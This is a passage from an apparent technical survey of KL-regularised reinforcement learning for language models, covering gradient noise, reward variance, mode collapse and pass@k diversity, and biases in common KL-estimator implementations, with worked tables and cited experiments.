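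Over many steps, the two terms grow at different rates. If the true gradient stays roughly constant, T steps carry the policy T times as far, and the KL grows with T². Independent errors partly cancel, so their KL grows only in proportion to T. To see the sizes involved, suppose a policy has 10,000 independent parameters, F is the identity matrix, and the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and depends on only one parameter. With batches of 100 responses:

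| Learning rate | Steps | Gain in reward | KL from the true gradient (nats) | KL from noise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

On the first step, 99 per cent of the KL comes from noise. After 100 steps, noise accounts for half. Taking ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate reaches the same reward with a tenth of the noise, but uses ten times as many samples. At a fixed total distance, the KL from noise is proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. Wang and colleagues found that sampling noise changes the expected objective by an amount also proportional to η/B.

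In Gao and colleagues' unpenalised PPO runs, KL grew roughly quadratically with the number of steps, T. This growth is not itself a sign of waste, because steady steps also raise reward in proportion to T, so reward grows with √KL, as it does on the frontier for Gaussian rewards. Independent noise would have made KL grow linearly, so the quadratic growth is some evidence that noise was not the main source of divergence. The runs' low reward per nat more probably came from steady movement in inefficient directions.

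The claim that noise adds no expected reward holds only for small steps. In real models, even random rewards can change performance. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on fixed sets of responses to arithmetic problems, with rewards assigned at random. They ran each combination of checkpoint and responses 16 times, for 500 updates each. The later checkpoint started at 13.5 per cent accuracy and gained an average of 13.7 percentage points when trained on its own responses. The best of these runs ended at 57 per cent. The earlier checkpoint, trained on the same responses and rewards, gained an average of only 2.9 points. Random movement can evidently bring out abilities that a model already has, so over a whole run noise can help as well as harm.

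### One score for a whole response

Much of the noise comes from how training assigns credit. In the simplest policy gradient, the same advantage multiplies the log-probability gradient of every token in the response. If a 1,000-token solution succeeds because of one good decision, the update also raises the probability of the other 999 tokens, including arbitrary choices of wording.

Updates to the probabilities of tokens that have no effect on the reward cancel on average, because each such token's log-probability gradient has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the advantage. They do not fully cancel within a single batch, and the remainder adds to the divergence.

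*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) quantifies the problem for agents that take many turns before receiving one score. It calls a turn routine if the choice of action does not affect the distribution of the final score, and decisive otherwise. It compares a method that gives the whole sequence one advantage with a method that uses a perfect value function to give each turn its own. In both methods, only decisive turns contribute to the expected gradient, but the value function also removes the noise from routine turns by setting their advantage to exactly zero. The turn-by-turn method's signal-to-noise ratio, divided by that of the whole-sequence method, grows as 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of turns that are decisive. When that share falls from one in four to one in 100, this quotient grows fivefold.

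In a small artificial environment, this formula explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the measured ratio over a fifty-fold range of ρ. The environment was built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the result is better evidence that the calculation is correct than that it applies to language models. A real value function makes errors, which reduce the benefit. The noise also shrinks if the policy is nearly certain of its routine choices, as language models often are about the next token.

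Measurements on trained language models suggest that training changes the next-token distribution very little at most positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained on verifiable rewards, at every position in the trained models' responses. There was almost no divergence at more than 83 per cent of positions with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that loosens the upper clipping limit and has no KL penalty, and at more than 98 per cent with SimpleRL, a more constrained version of GRPO.

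The few large changes also accounted for most of the improvement. The original model's accuracy was about 8 per cent on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. When the SimpleRL model chose 3.9 per cent of the tokens, at the positions where the two models differed most, accuracy rose above 25 per cent, about the SimpleRL model's level. For DAPO, choosing 7.8 per cent of the tokens raised accuracy above 44 per cent.

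Averaging over many responses therefore seems to remove most of the irrelevant movement, but small changes can still add up. The 7.8 per cent of tokens in the DAPO experiment came to about 280 per response, which implies responses of roughly 3,600 tokens. At that length, a divergence of 0.001 nats per token would be invisible on a histogram but would add 3.6 nats to the response. Chan and colleagues achieved faster learning by dividing the same total reward among tokens, which is more direct evidence that a single score at the end makes training less efficient.

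### Responses that training never samples

The penalised objective can give great weight to a response that the reference policy almost never produces. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, poor, fair and excellent, with rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. At β = 1, tilting multiplies the probability of the excellent response by e¹⁰ before normalisation, so its probability under the tilted distribution is about 0.93.

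A policy gradient barely moves towards it. If the policy has a separate logit for each response (an unnormalised log-probability), the gradient on a logit is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

| Response | Reference probability | Probability at β = 1 | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.600 | 0.025 | −0.245 | −0.41 |
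| Fair | 0.399 | 0.046 | +0.236 | +0.59 |
| Excellent | 0.001 | 0.929 | +0.010 | +9.59 |

These gradients are exact. If we instead estimate the gradient from 100 sampled responses, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them is excellent, and then the estimate contains no information about the reward for an excellent response.

Training on the other two responses also makes the excellent one rarer. If the logit of the fair response rises and that of the poor one falls by the same amount until the fair one has a probability of 99 per cent, the probability of the excellent one falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 5,000. The policy then has an expected reward of 0.99 at a divergence of 0.86 nats, where the frontier is 2.33.

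*h1* (2025) derives a signal-to-noise ratio for long multi-step problems proportional to the number of samples times the probability of success. So if success becomes ten times rarer, training needs ten times as many samples for an equally clear gradient.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a limit that no change of algorithm can avoid. They considered methods that can sample from the model but cannot list every possible response. In the worst case, such a method needs a number of draws on the order of:

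min{C_max, exp(R/β)}

C_max is the largest factor by which the tilted distribution raises any response's probability, and R is the largest possible reward. In the three-response example, C_max is about 930. For rewards between 0 and 1, exp(R/β) is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. Deliberately looking for informative responses can reduce the number of reward evaluations, but not the number of draws.

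Best-of-N has the same difficulty, since it also needs about 1/p draws to find a response with probability p. But it samples from the reference policy for every request, whereas a policy gradient method samples from the policy produced by its earlier updates. Sampling from the updated policy helps if success becomes more common during training, but hurts if early updates favour a mediocre response.

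The token-level measurements are consistent with this. At positions where the two models differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time with DAPO and more than 90 per cent with SimpleRL. Training mostly reinforced choices that the original model would already have sampled. We cannot tell from these measurements whether there were better responses that neither run found.

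### Rewards that barely differ between responses

Training can also be slow if good responses earn barely more reward than the rest, even when they are easy to sample. The gradient g is the average of (r − m)·s(y), where m is the average reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of s(y). If all likely responses to a prompt receive nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if the reward ranks them perfectly.

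Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that this can hold back a whole run. Their measure, reward variance, is the variance of the reward over the policy's responses to a prompt. The time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to:

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy, with or without a KL penalty. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small, so a small initial gradient cannot grow quickly. It assumes exact gradients and an infinitesimal learning rate.

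A more accurate reward model can therefore raise the true reward more slowly. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart it scores them. For a policy with a separate logit per response, Razin and colleagues proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. Training with a reward model that ranks almost every pair incorrectly, but scores a suitable good response far above the others, can do so in time proportional to 1/p, where p is the policy's initial probability of that response.

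They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a larger reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A further reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between responses. After normalising the rewards to a common scale, they measured:

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
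|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed version of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained policies with RLOO for six passes over the prompts. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For roughly the first two passes, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the increase in true reward. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the increase in true reward, at 0.94. These correlations cover only a handful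 of reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so they are better evidence that variance matters than of the size of its effect.

The high-variance proxies lost their advantage with longer training. True reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. In a second set of experiments with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

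Low reward variance makes training slow but not necessarily wasteful of KL. Multiplying every reward by a constant changes the length of a gradient step but not its direction, so it does not change the reward gained per nat. Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models usually needed less KL to reach a given true reward. A slow run may therefore look poor after a fixed number of steps but good on a reward–KL plot. Raising the learning rate does not fully fix slow training, because it amplifies noise as well as signal. Rescaling the rewards did not change the pattern in preliminary tests. Best-of-N does not have this problem, because only the reward model's ranking of the samples matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

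### Whether the path matters if training converges

There is a serious objection to all of this. The penalised objective has its maximum on the frontier, so a flexible policy with exact gradients and enough steps should end there whichever way it travels. The mathematics supports the objection. With a separate logit for each response, the gradient on a logit is:

π(y) · (penalised reward of y − average penalised reward)

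The penalised reward is r − β · log(π/π_ref). The gradient vanishes for every response only if all responses have the same penalised reward. Among policies with no zero probabilities, only the tilted distribution has this property, so training cannot get stuck at any other such policy.

The two-parameter example shows how a plain gradient corrects its early mistakes. With β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, training on the penalised objective gives:

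| Steps | Gain in reward | KL (nats) | Highest gain at that KL | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.101 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.139 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.644 | 0.206 | 0.645 | 99.8% |

The penalty stops the steep parameter at its best value on the first step, while the flat parameter continues to improve. Without the penalty, the share would stay at 20 per cent. The penalty therefore improves the policies reached during training as well as determining the final one. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on mathematics problems showed the same effect, reaching the same reward at a lower KL when the penalty was stronger.

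However, the correction takes longer when β is small. At β = 0.001, the same example achieves only about 20 per cent of the highest gain after 100 steps. At this β, the flat parameter takes around 100,000 steps to cover most of the distance to its optimum, compared with 100 steps at β = 1. Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly stop RLHF after a few passes over the data, partly to avoid overoptimisation. A run that stops early has the reward and divergence of an intermediate policy, which depend on the path it took.

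Finite samples also weaken the objection. An exact gradient gives a small push to a response with probability one in a billion, but a run that samples a million responses will almost certainly never see it. Noise matters less near the optimum if the code subtracts the penalty from each response's reward, because at the optimum every response has the same penalised reward and the advantages vanish. If the code estimates the reward and penalty terms separately, noise can persist, and a constant learning rate then keeps the policy moving around the optimum.

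Clipping can also change the policy that training ends up with, because it alters the average update. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this with random rewards, for which the exact reward gradient is zero. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, still fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The lower clipping limit raised entropy and the upper limit lowered it. The effect was still clear with a KL penalty of β = 0.001. More training steps would not remove this kind of bias, but taking only one gradient step per batch does, because clipping then has no effect.

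## Diagnosis: limited policies, small penalties and loss of diversity

Training on the penalised objective ends at the tilted distribution if the gradients are exact and every response has its own logit. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so it may be unable to represent the tilted distribution, a problem called policy misspecification. Combined with a small penalty, misspecification can lead to mode collapse, in which a few responses receive nearly all the probability although many others are equally good. Collapse can also occur because the tilted distribution is itself concentrated, or because training fails to reach it even when the model could represent it.

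### Targets that a language model cannot represent

With a 0/1 reward, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero. To reproduce the filtered model, a language model would have to give each next token the probability:

(reference probability of the token) × (chance of success after it) / (chance of success before it)

The chance of success is the probability that the reference policy would finish the response correctly. Halfway through a proof, the model would need to compute how likely each possible next step was to lead to a correct proof. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no model that generates text token by token can match the filtered model. Memorising one correct response is much easier, because the model only has to give a high probability to a single token at each position.

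The two directions of KL divergence treat this target very differently. If the tilted distribution succeeds with probability s, then:

KL(filtered model‖tilted distribution) = log(1/s)

This falls to zero as β shrinks and s approaches 1. But KL(tilted distribution‖filtered model) is infinite at every positive β, because the tilted distribution gives some probability to incorrect responses, which the filtered model never produces. Any ordinary language model also gives incorrect responses some probability, so developers cannot train a policy by minimising KL(policy‖filtered model), but they can minimise KL(filtered model‖policy), which is finite.

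KL-regularised training minimises KL(policy‖tilted distribution), which is also finite. Each percentage point of failure adds 0.01/β to this divergence, while the amount added by dropping correct responses does not depend on β. When β is small, a slightly higher success rate therefore outweighs a large loss of variety.

Dymetman illustrates this with five responses whose reference probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are correct. The table gives the penalised objective for four policies:

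| Policy | Probabilities | Success rate | KL from the reference (nats) | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0) | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Varied | (0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04) | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Concentrated | (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01) | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Single response | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

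The filtered model has the highest objective at both values of β. If the model can represent only the other three policies, the varied policy is best at β = 0.1. Below about β = 0.064, the concentrated policy has a higher objective than the varied one, and at β = 0.01 the best policy gives the same response every time. Yet the varied policy is much closer to the filtered model. Turning it into the filtered model requires moving 7 per cent of its probability, compared with 54 per cent for the concentrated policy.

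### Collapse in a toy model

Dymetman also trained a policy small enough for exact calculation. Each response has three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and it is correct if the first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The reference policy succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so it cannot compare the last token with the first. Gradient ascent on the penalised objective gave:

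| β | What the trained policy generates |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | One sequence 37% of the time, and about 18 others |
| 0.2 | Three sequences 97% of the time, each repeating a single token |
| 0.1 | One sequence 97% of the time |
| 0.01 | The same sequence 99.6% of the time |

The pattern held for eight randomly generated reference policies. At β = 0.02 the average success rate was 99.6 per cent, but the trained policies were about twice as far from the filtered model as the closest bigram policies Dymetman could find.

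However, a policy that is close to the filtered model is not necessarily useful. The bigram policy that minimises KL(filtered model‖policy) succeeds only 39 per cent of the time, hardly better than the reference. A bigram policy that is always correct inevitably loses some variety. Its middle token has to determine the last one, so it can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences.

The final step from three sequences to one is avoidable. A bigram policy can choose its first token at random and copy it twice. If it chooses the three resulting sequences in proportion to their reference probabilities, its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/q), where q is the sum of those probabilities. A policy that always gives the same one of the three has the same success rate but a larger divergence, so its objective is lower at every β, and gradient ascent must have stopped short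 of the optimum.

Dymetman reports a similar failure even though the policy could represent the filtered model. At small β, early updates towards correctness made the policy nearly deterministic before it could get close to the target. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The toy results therefore reflect both misspecification and a failure of optimisation, and only misspecification requires a more flexible model.

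### Why plain gradients favour the likelier answer

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived how this failure arises without a penalty. For a policy with a separate logit per answer, trained with exact gradients on expected reward alone, the probabilities of answers i and j change as follows:

rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·A_i − p_j·A_j

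A is the advantage. Two correct answers have the same positive advantage, so the likelier one pulls ahead. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 30 and 20 per cent, and a wrong answer has the other 50. Solving the equations gives:

| Success rate | Ratio of the two correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 99% | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 13 |

The ratio keeps growing, but slowly, because both advantages shrink as failures become rare. The policy therefore loses the most variety in gaining the last few percentage points of accuracy.

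Sinha and colleagues claim too much when they conclude that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm or regularisation. A natural gradient step changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage alone, so equally rewarded answers keep the same probability ratio. With a KL penalty, the objective is no longer expected reward alone, and at its optimum equally rewarded answers have the same probability ratio as under the reference policy.

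In a small experiment that supports this, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*) trained a policy over 100 actions with two separate regions of equal reward. GRPO kept both regions at every positive β they tried. Self-distillation, in which a policy learns from a copy of itself that is given a correct answer, collapsed to one region at every β. GRPO does reduce diversity in language models, but they attribute this to optimisation rather than to the optimum of its objective.

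### How concentrated is the exact optimum?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, disagree. They argue that under common settings the tilted distribution itself lacks variety, so that perfect training would still produce collapse. Their argument starts from the ratio between two responses, in which the normalising constant Z cancels:

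π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp(Δ/β)

Δ is the reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. If a reward model scores two equally good poems 0.8 and 0.9, the tilted distribution gives the first almost no probability.

When a less likely response has the higher reward, β determines which response is more likely in the tilted distribution. In one of their examples, the rewards are 0.75 and 1.0, and the better response is 6.7 times less likely under the reference policy. The two are equally likely after tilting when β is 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. At β = 0.15, the worse response is somewhat more likely. At 0.10, the better one is 1.8 times as likely, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely.

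If two methods earn equal rewards, exp(Δ/β) is 1, so a correct method that the reference policy uses 15 times less often than the other stays 15 times less common at every β.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this second case as collapse because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability. By that standard, the reference policy has often collapsed already. The tilted distribution keeps the reference policy's imbalance among correct responses without increasing it, so tied rewards cannot explain why training makes a model less varied. Unequal rewards can explain this loss of diversity, and the explanation is convincing when the reward model gives continuous scores and β is small.

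*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes the opposite position, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, so does the KL-regularised optimum. The proof is correct for any positive β and finite rewards, but it allows a response to have a probability of 10⁻⁴³, which means it will almost certainly never be sampled. The result is useful in practice only when the differences in reward are not much larger than β, or when good responses have tied rewards. It also applies only to the optimum, so a policy that cannot represent or reach the optimum can still collapse.

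### Success over many samples

The main evidence that trained language models have lost diversity comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single prompt, pass@k is the success rate of best-of-k sampling with a perfect checker.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests covered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Even trained models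 that led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 fell behind as k grew.

One objection is that many samples give a weak model many chances to guess the final answer. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On competition problems from AIME 2024, the original model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing does not appear to explain the reversal, though these checks covered few problems. It is even less of a concern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

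Average accuracy can rise while pass@k falls if training helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 50 per cent of the time and the other half 1 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 95 per cent and zero. Average accuracy rises from 25.5 to 47.5 per cent, but pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

This calculation also shows that pass@k does not measure diversity among correct answers. A model that gives the same correct proof every time has a pass@k of 100 per cent on that problem. Pass@k falls only on problems where the success rate falls, for example because the model has settled on one approach that does not work there.

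With a 0/1 reward, the exact optimum (the tilted distribution) has a higher pass@k than the reference policy on every prompt that the reference policy sometimes solves. A decline in pass@k is therefore evidence of misspecification, incomplete optimisation or poor generalisation from the training problems to the test problems, rather than evidence that the tilted distribution was a bad target, which the account by GX-Chen and colleagues would suggest. Many of these runs also had no KL penalty, so they had no unique target.

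The data from Yue and colleagues do not establish their stronger claim that the original model is an upper bound on what current training can achieve. As they acknowledge, a language model can produce any response given enough samples, so their result depends on stopping at a practical k. A skill that the original model shows once in a million attempts would look new at k = 1,024. The experiments also cover only particular training runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and longer or more exploratory training could have different results.

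Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that pass@k still rose steeply with k after GRPO on a path-finding task, whereas it was nearly flat after self-distillation. This comparison does not show whether GRPO had lost coverage relative to the starting model. They also counted the distinct kinds of route in the answers. GRPO's variety was fairly low by this measure, and rewarding variety directly raised it considerably.

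### Aiming at the filtered model with other divergences

If the choice of divergence causes the loss of variety, a different divergence should reduce it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested this with a family of divergences that runs from KL(filtered model‖policy) at α = 0 to KL(policy‖filtered model) as α approaches 1. Their method replaces the reward of a response with:

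(filtered-model probability / policy probability)^(1−α) − 1

An incorrect response always receives a reward of −1. A correct response receives a larger reward if the policy produces it too rarely. If its probability under the policy has fallen to one-sixteenth of its probability under the filtered model, it receives 7 at α = 0.25 but only 0.003 at α = 0.999, almost the same as any other correct response. Training at α = 0.999 is therefore close to an ordinary policy gradient with no penalty. Very large rewards make training unstable at low α, so the code caps them at 10.

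They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem-proving model from DeepSeek on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They then drew 256 proofs for each of 200 test problems:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
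| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty solved 11 fewer problems than the untrained model at 256 samples. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, it produced 16 identical proofs. Lower values of α preserved more coverage but improved accuracy less.

The ordinary KL penalty did nearly as well as α = 0.25, which solved only three more problems. α = 0.96 almost matched GRPO's accuracy and solved ten more problems, but some of this advantage is probably noise, since pass@256 was 84.5 per cent at α = 0.95 and 81.5 per cent at α = 0.97. Kruszewski and colleagues tested GRPO only at β = 0 and β = 0.1, and an intermediate penalty might have given a similar compromise. The results also do not show whether a low α helps by changing the best policy that the model can represent or the path that training takes. Kruszewski and colleagues propose raising α gradually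 during training to find out.

Other researchers see the penalty as part of the problem. *SAGE* (2026) reports that weakening or replacing it can improve pass@k, but often makes training unstable or lowers pass@1. In the theorem-proving experiment, however, removing the penalty lowered pass@256 and raised pass@1. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the penalty makes the policy copy the whole shape of the reference distribution, and proposes requiring only that the policy keep covering the responses that are likely under the reference.

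### Rewarding rare correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target instead of the divergence. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks out the responses in a batch whose reward reaches a threshold. The one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every other response y above the threshold then receives the reward:

r(z) + β · log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

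Substituting this into the tilted distribution cancels π_ref(y), so every good response has the same probability. At β = 0.001, a correct answer 15 times rarer than the anchor needs a reward bonus of only 0.0027.

In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was rewarded for answering either 1 or 2. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer, while many MARA runs gave both about equally often. The optimum of the ordinary objective would have kept both answers in the reference policy's proportions. Unless the reference policy almost never gave one of them, the optimisation process must have caused part of the collapse, and MARA corrected for that as well as changing the target.

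The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. In drug discovery, MARA found 4 to 13 per cent more distinct high-scoring molecules than an established method, though several of these differences were within the variation between runs. On creative questions, it scored higher than GRPO on a separate reward model, but its responses were no more varied in meaning than GRPO's and less varied than the original model's.

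Giving correct responses equal probability is also a questionable aim for long text. A problem can have an enormous number of correct but rambling solutions, each very unlikely under the reference policy. MARA's target removes the reference policy's preference for clear solutions over these.

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse-probability scaling, which divides each reward by the frequency of the answer in its group of samples. If six of eight samples give one correct answer and two give another, each of the six receives a reward of 1.33 and each of the two receives 4. Both answers then receive a total of 8, so the more common answer no longer gains from its frequency. In theory, training settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward.

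On HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers, they measured the share of valid answers that each trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large improvements, averaged over five runs, but they depend on the settings. With groups of four samples, the method found only 17.6 per cent of the answers on causal graphs. With groups of 32, it found between 25.6 and 35.3 per cent, depending on a limit that prevents very rare answers from receiving extreme rewards.

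The method also needs answers that recur. If all eight samples are different proofs, each has a frequency of one in eight, and the method scales them all equally unless the developer first groups them by approach. Reward models add a further difficulty because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary. Adding 1 to rewards of 0 and 1 changes the target probabilities from 0 and 1 to one-third and two-thirds, but leaves the tilted distribution unchanged.

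## Audits of training code: how the KL term is estimated and differentiated

Training code often doesn't follow the gradient of the penalised objective, even allowing for sampling noise and clipping. The previous two sections assumed that it does. The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so the code estimates it from sampled responses, and some code then differentiates the estimate automatically. The resulting gradient can be wrong on average even when the estimate itself is correct on average.

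### Three estimates of the divergence

For a response y sampled from the policy, let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). Training code commonly uses one of three estimates of KL(π‖π_ref), which John Schulman described in a blog post:

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ · (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

k1 is the log ratio itself, so its average over the policy's responses is the KL divergence by definition. Individual values vary widely and can be negative. k3 adds ρ − 1, which averages zero over the policy's responses, so k3 also has the right average. It is never negative, and it is much less noisy when the two policies are close. k2 is an approximation that is accurate only near the reference.

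Suppose a policy chooses between two outcomes and gives the first a probability of 0.6, while the reference gives it 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.020 nats. An estimate from one sample has a standard deviation of 0.199 with k1 and 0.0055 with k3. If the policy's probability is 0.9 instead, the divergence is 0.368 nats and the standard deviations are 0.66 and 0.67, so k3 no longer has lower variance than k1.

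All three use only the probability of the sampled token at each position, although the model computes a probability for every possible next token. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) recommends using the full next-token distributions, which gives an unbiased estimate with lower variance and takes almost no extra computation.

### Why a good estimate can have the wrong gradient

The KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways. The policy's probabilities appear in the log ratio, and they also determine which responses the average runs over. For any estimate k, the product rule gives:

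∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k · ∇log π]

If the code adds the estimate to the loss, automatic differentiation produces only E_π[∇k]. By that point the samples are fixed, so the software cannot take into account that a different policy would have produced different samples. Tang and Munos, in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what remains for each estimate:

- **k1.** The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise.
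- **k2.** The gradient is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π. Its average is exactly the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), even though k2 itself is a biased estimate.
- **k3.** The gradient is (1 − ρ) · ∇log π. The average of ∇log π is zero, and weighting by ρ turns an average over the policy's responses into one over the reference's. What remains is −E_ref[∇log π], the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π).

A k3 loss penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one it estimates. The penalty comes entirely from the ρ − 1 term, which is included only to reduce noise in the estimate. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the average estimate unchanged but multiplies the penalty by the same constant.

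### In the loss or in the reward

The other common approach, used by Ziegler and colleagues, is to subtract β times the estimate from the reward. The code then treats the estimate as a constant, and the policy gradient multiplies it by ∇log π. This produces E_π[k · ∇log π], the term that is missing when the estimate is in the loss. For k1, this term is the whole gradient of the KL divergence, because the other term, E_π[∇k1], is zero.

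For k3 it is the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) minus the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). This difference is close to zero near the reference and can point in the wrong direction further from it. The table shows this for the two-outcome policy when the first outcome has probability 0.9 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference. The true divergence is 0.368 nats, and its gradient with respect to the first outcome's logit is 0.20.

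| Estimate | Average value | Gradient from the loss | Gradient from the reward | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| k2 | 0.285 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| k3 | 0.368 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

Putting k3 in the loss makes the pull towards the reference twice as strong as intended. If k3 is in the reward instead, the penalty pushes the first outcome's probability above 0.9, which moves the policy further from the reference.

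### The policy that a k3 loss aims for

If the response is a single choice, training with k3 in the loss maximises E[r] − β · KL(π_ref‖π). Tang and Munos give the optimum:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The resulting policy differs from the tilted distribution but can still lie on the reward–KL frontier. When the reward is 0 or 1, the formula multiplies every correct response's probability by one factor and every incorrect response's by another, so it keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities within each group. Every such policy that succeeds more often than the reference is on the frontier.

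Using k3 as a loss changes which point on the frontier a given β selects. Suppose the reference policy succeeds half of the time and β is 0.1. The tilted distribution fails about once in 22,000 attempts, while the optimum with a k3 loss fails 4.8 per cent of the time. The intended penalty would give that same policy at β = 0.33.

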